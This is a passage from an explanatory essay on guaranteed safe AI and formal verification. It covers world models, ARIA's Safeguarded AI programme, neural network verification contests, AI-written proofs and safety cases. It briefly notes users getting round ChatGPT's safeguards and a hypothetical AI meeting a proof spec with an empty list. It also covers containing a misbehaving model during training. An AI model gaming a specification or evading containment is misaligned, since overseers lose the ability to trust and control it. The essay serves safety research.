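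The proof about the guard assumes that a stored number stays the same until the program changes it, but the hardware may not behave that way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the machines that run them. In some memory chips, for example, a program that reads one row of cells often enough can flip bits in the neighbouring rows. One flipped bit in the memory that holds our user's balance could turn 100 into 1,124, and the guard would then approve a payment of £500.

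A system may also contain a learned part that nobody knows how to analyse. For example, we might prove that a self-driving car brakes whenever its camera software reports a pedestrian. But that software is a neural network, and to prove that it reports every pedestrian, we would first need a mathematical definition of which images contain one. Nobody has such a definition, which is why engineers train a network for the job. If the network misses someone in an unusual costume, the car can hit them even though the theorem still holds.

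### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to close these gaps by extending proofs from software to hardware and then to infrastructure. They start from the fact that even the most capable AI can't prove a false theorem or do something impossible. They propose three steps:

1. Use AI to discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. Have AI turn these into proof-carrying code.
3. Build computers that refuse to run anything else.

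They extend the third step to other machines. In one of their examples, terrorists want to use AI to design, manufacture and spread a virus. The design software, the laboratory's DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the terrorists would have to get past all of them. Further rules would control who can change these requirements, for instance by requiring a vote.

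The argument depends on what "impossible" means, because the flipped bit is impossible in a model where memory never changes by itself but happens in real memory chips. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want the hardware to come with proofs too. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this plan as starting with simple sensors, memory and processors. Each would have a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a way to reveal any failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems.

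Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, offer a more general framework. A "guaranteed safe" AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

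With a world model, the guarantee can cover outcomes as well as the system's own actions. The model doesn't have to predict everything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible actions and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe under every action in the set.

Suppose that a car must never hit a pedestrian, and that in the world model, people can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Someone 6 metres from the car's path needs at least 2 seconds to reach it. If the car can stop within 1.5 seconds, it will be stationary by then, whatever the person decides to do. A more cautious model, in which people can run at 8 metres per second, would make the guarantee more reliable. But the same person could then reach the car's path in 0.75 seconds, so the car would have to drive more slowly, which would make it less useful.

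Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the world while the system runs. If the car detected someone moving faster than the model allows, that would show the model was wrong, and the car could switch to a simpler backup system that brings it safely to a stop.

Their main argument for this effort is that testing can't give enough confidence. Testers spent months looking for weaknesses in ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. Other kinds of engineering have needed theory as well as tests. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better understanding of structures has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This comparison supports having a theory of why a system is safe, but it doesn't show that the theory must provide proofs. Engineers calculate the load a bridge can carry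 and then add a safety margin because they know their models are imperfect.

### How much of the world a model can cover

In 2024, a critic of both papers argued online that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't give us strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. One of the critic's examples is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of the computer system that guided the landing, and the check covered every permitted input. It didn't guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Mars missions have historically failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

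The critic considers biology even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a system that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any given DNA sequence is below some limit. The critic replies that predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body over several years. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell much simpler than ours, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

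Even a perfect simulation would need the body's initial state as input. Researchers at Google have mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map takes up 1.4 million gigabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the laws of physics aren't enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that we have to learn by observation.

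A defender of provably safe systems told the critic that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and rules for safe design. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worried that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within certain limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. This is a reasonable answer to Goertzel but not to the critic, because knowing the laws that govern a cell doesn't make it practical to calculate what the cell will do.

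Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex by arguing that an AI that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. However, we might not be able to read the AI's own model. That model would also only need to be right about the plan the AI chose, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan it might choose.

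Their other reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model writes them down where others can challenge them. They also give a simple way to include doubts about the model in the guarantee. Suppose that an AI provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and that at each step the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong. Then the AI meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

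(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 0.001 per day, this is 99.3 per cent for a week but only 69 per cent for a year. Partly for this reason, it might be better to approve a system for a short time and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again.

No proof provides the value of ε, the model's error rate. We have to estimate it by comparing the model with the world, so the guarantee depends on the kind of evidence it was meant to improve on. The error rate may also rise once an AI uses the model to choose its actions. If the AI searches millions of plans for one that scores highly in the model, it may well pick one that scores highly only because the model is wrong.

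The two sides disagree less about simpler specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, and Dalrymple and colleagues add a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain known pathogens. The synthesiser's specification can be a list of forbidden sequences, so the machine only has to compare each order with the list, and the proof doesn't require a model of the human body. But the machine would still accept an order for a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Another participant in the debate, who favours code with proofs, gave the example of proving that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but still found the larger proposals unrealistic. The defender agreed that switching to verified systems would be difficult, but expected both the danger from AI and the power of theorem-proving tools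 to grow quickly.

Bill Hibbard objects that AI research has moved from logic to statistical learning, so a theory of agents that prove theorems may not apply to the systems people build. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that language models look far too messy to verify, and expect that the most powerful systems in their plan mostly won't be neural networks. They hope that AI can translate what networks have learned into ordinary code, but admit that this may require an AI as capable as people, by which time it could be too late. In the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, the verifier can check each of the AI's outputs without examining how the AI produced it, so no translation is required. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software could compete with generally capable AI.

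### Where the British programme stands

The largest test of these ideas so far, the Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, started the programme in 2024. ARIA originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

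Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, that the programme changed because AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected and international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have trained AI models and moved the money to software tools that help AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, is now its technical adviser.

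Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the system to verify is mostly software, so the proof depends on fewer assumptions about the physical world. There is also a precedent in an earlier American programme, whose verified components, including the operating system kernel from our first section, withstood prolonged attacks by testers on real machines, among them a helicopter with people on board. The programme's proofs took a lot of human work, and Ammann hopes AI will make such proofs practical for much larger systems.

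The new plan is closer to what the critics thought possible, but ARIA hasn't accepted their whole argument. Ammann still wants to model systems that combine software, physical processes and neural networks, and mentions balancing an energy grid and designing clinical trials as later uses. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects its most important applications to come from other people after that.

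### What we can prove about a neural network

Researchers can already prove some things about neural networks. The most common example is *local robustness*, which means that a network gives the same answer for every input close to a particular one. Suppose that a network classifies a picture x₀ as a stop sign. Its answer is robust within a distance ε if, for every picture x in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in x₀ by at most ε,

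score(stop sign, x) > score(any other class, x).

There are far too many such pictures to test, so a verifier works with ranges of numbers. A tiny network shows how. Its only input is x, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and it calculates

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), z = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

Here z is the correct class's score minus the only other class's score, so we want to prove that z is always positive. Since h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, z must be at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so this bound doesn't prove that z is positive. It is too low because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which can't happen.

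The verifier can solve this by splitting the range in two. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and z is at least 0.5. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and z is again at least 0.5. Together, the two cases prove the answer never changes. But each part of a network that might need a split can double the number of cases, so 30 such parts can produce more than a billion cases. Much of the research in this field aims to find better bounds so that the verifier needs fewer splits.

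Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest contest between such verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It had 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to 138 million. The largest network classifies images, and verifiers had an average of 20 minutes for each of its 18 problems. A verifier scores nothing on a problem if it runs out of time, so the network's inclusion doesn't mean that any verifier proved something about it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the contest.

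The competition also shows how a model of a machine can differ from the machine. Many verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round each result. When the right class leads by a tiny amount, rounding can change the network's answer. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it broke the property to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory results could then both be correct, because one verifier could prove the exact property while another found a counterexample to the looser version. The organisers now require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and they run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. In borderline cases, the result can still depend on which version they use.

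A robust answer can also be wrong. A network that classifies every picture as a stop sign is perfectly robust. A proof of robustness for one picture of a stop sign doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign from another angle, which may differ in almost every pixel.

Some properties are more directly about safety. One group of networks in the competition, with only about 13,000 parameters each, comes from a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network receives five numbers describing where two aircraft are and how they are moving, and advises the pilot whether to turn. A verifier can prove that the network never gives certain bad advice across a range of situations. The guarantee is useful as long as the sensor readings are correct and the pilot follows the advice.

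### When AI writes the proofs

Verification has always required a lot of expert labour, and AI may soon provide most of it. Tegmark and Omohundro report that a system from OpenAI proved 56.5 per cent of a collection of formal theorems in 2020, and that one from Meta proved 82.6 per cent two years later. Ammann cites more recent results, including a November 2025 *Nature* paper by Hubert and colleagues on a system that learned by trial and error to write formal proofs at the level of a mathematical olympiad, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also from 2025, which learned to break a theorem into smaller goals and prove them separately.

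AI can write verifiers too. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write vibecheck, the verifier that took second place in the 2026 competition, over two months. But a program that decides whether a property holds is not itself a proof that someone else can check. In the competition, a claim that a network has a property stands unless another entrant finds a valid counterexample. The penalty for one wrong answer cancels the points from 15 right ones, which gives entrants a strong reason to be careful but doesn't guarantee that their answers are correct.

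Even if proofs become easier to produce, we still have to decide what to prove. Suppose we ask an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. The AI could return a program that outputs an empty list whatever the input. An empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is correct and very short. We forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

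A human programmer would probably have known what we meant. An AI that searches for any program with a valid proof has no reason to avoid returning the empty list, and may even find that program first because it is the easiest to prove correct. When proofs took a lot of work, the people who wrote them spent months thinking about the specification and often noticed mistakes in it. If an AI can produce a proof in minutes, a mistaken specification may go into use before anyone notices the mistake. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will come to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

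Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with this by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates differ. For the sorting program, it could show us the input 3, 1 with an empty output, and point out that one specification allows this and the other doesn't. Most people would see at once which one they wanted. The choice is much harder if the specification is about acceptable risk, such as how many false alarms are worth one prevented fraud. The people affected may disagree about this, and no proof can resolve that disagreement.

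Someone who receives a proof must also know that it applies to the system they are using. A customer of an online AI system can check a proof the company sends, but can't see which program is running on the company's computers. The 2024 critic thinks checking this would require continual physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to allow. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem and hopes that methods from cryptography and secure hardware will help.

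### Safety cases

If some claims about a system have proofs and others have only tests behind them, someone has to judge whether they add up to enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss how to do this for advanced AI with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for a long time. A small part of one for our payment system, with a learned fraud detector added, might look like this:

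| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The guard's code never approves a payment above the recorded balance | A machine-checked proof | The axioms about the programming language are wrong |
| The processor and memory work as the proof assumes | Tests by the manufacturer | Someone tampers with the memory |
| No payment bypasses the guard | An inspection of the account's settings | The bank adds a new way to pay |
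| The fraud detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 fraudulent bills | A test on past bills | Fraudsters change their methods |

The user is protected from overdrafts only if the first three claims are all true, so a more rigorous proof would help them little if nobody had checked the account's settings.

Statistics can support the last claim. If the detector catches all of 300 fraudulent bills chosen at random, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, because a detector that missed more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching all 300. A second, equally good detector would reduce the misses to 1 in 10,000 if the two fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues call this kind of calculation a standard technique in safety engineering. But if both detectors were trained on the same bills, they may miss the same frauds, and the second would add very little.

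Tests can also miss a kind of failure that nobody thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first used only internally. The model failed in ways the existing evaluations hadn't detected. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. If a safety case had included the claim that the original evaluations covered every important failure, OpenAI would have had to withdraw that claim and reconsider everything that depended on it.

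Most safety cases support a decision to start using a system. But an AI model can cause harm while its developers are still training or testing it, so they may need a safety case before training begins. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while it studied the results of smaller runs. Nobody can currently prove from the training code what a large model will learn, and a larger model may not behave like the smaller ones. The argument for starting such a run therefore also has to show that the developers could contain the model if it behaved badly. A proof could help with part of this, for example by showing that the program controlling network access blocks every connection that isn't on an approved list. The developers would still have to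 make sure the computers have no other way to connect.
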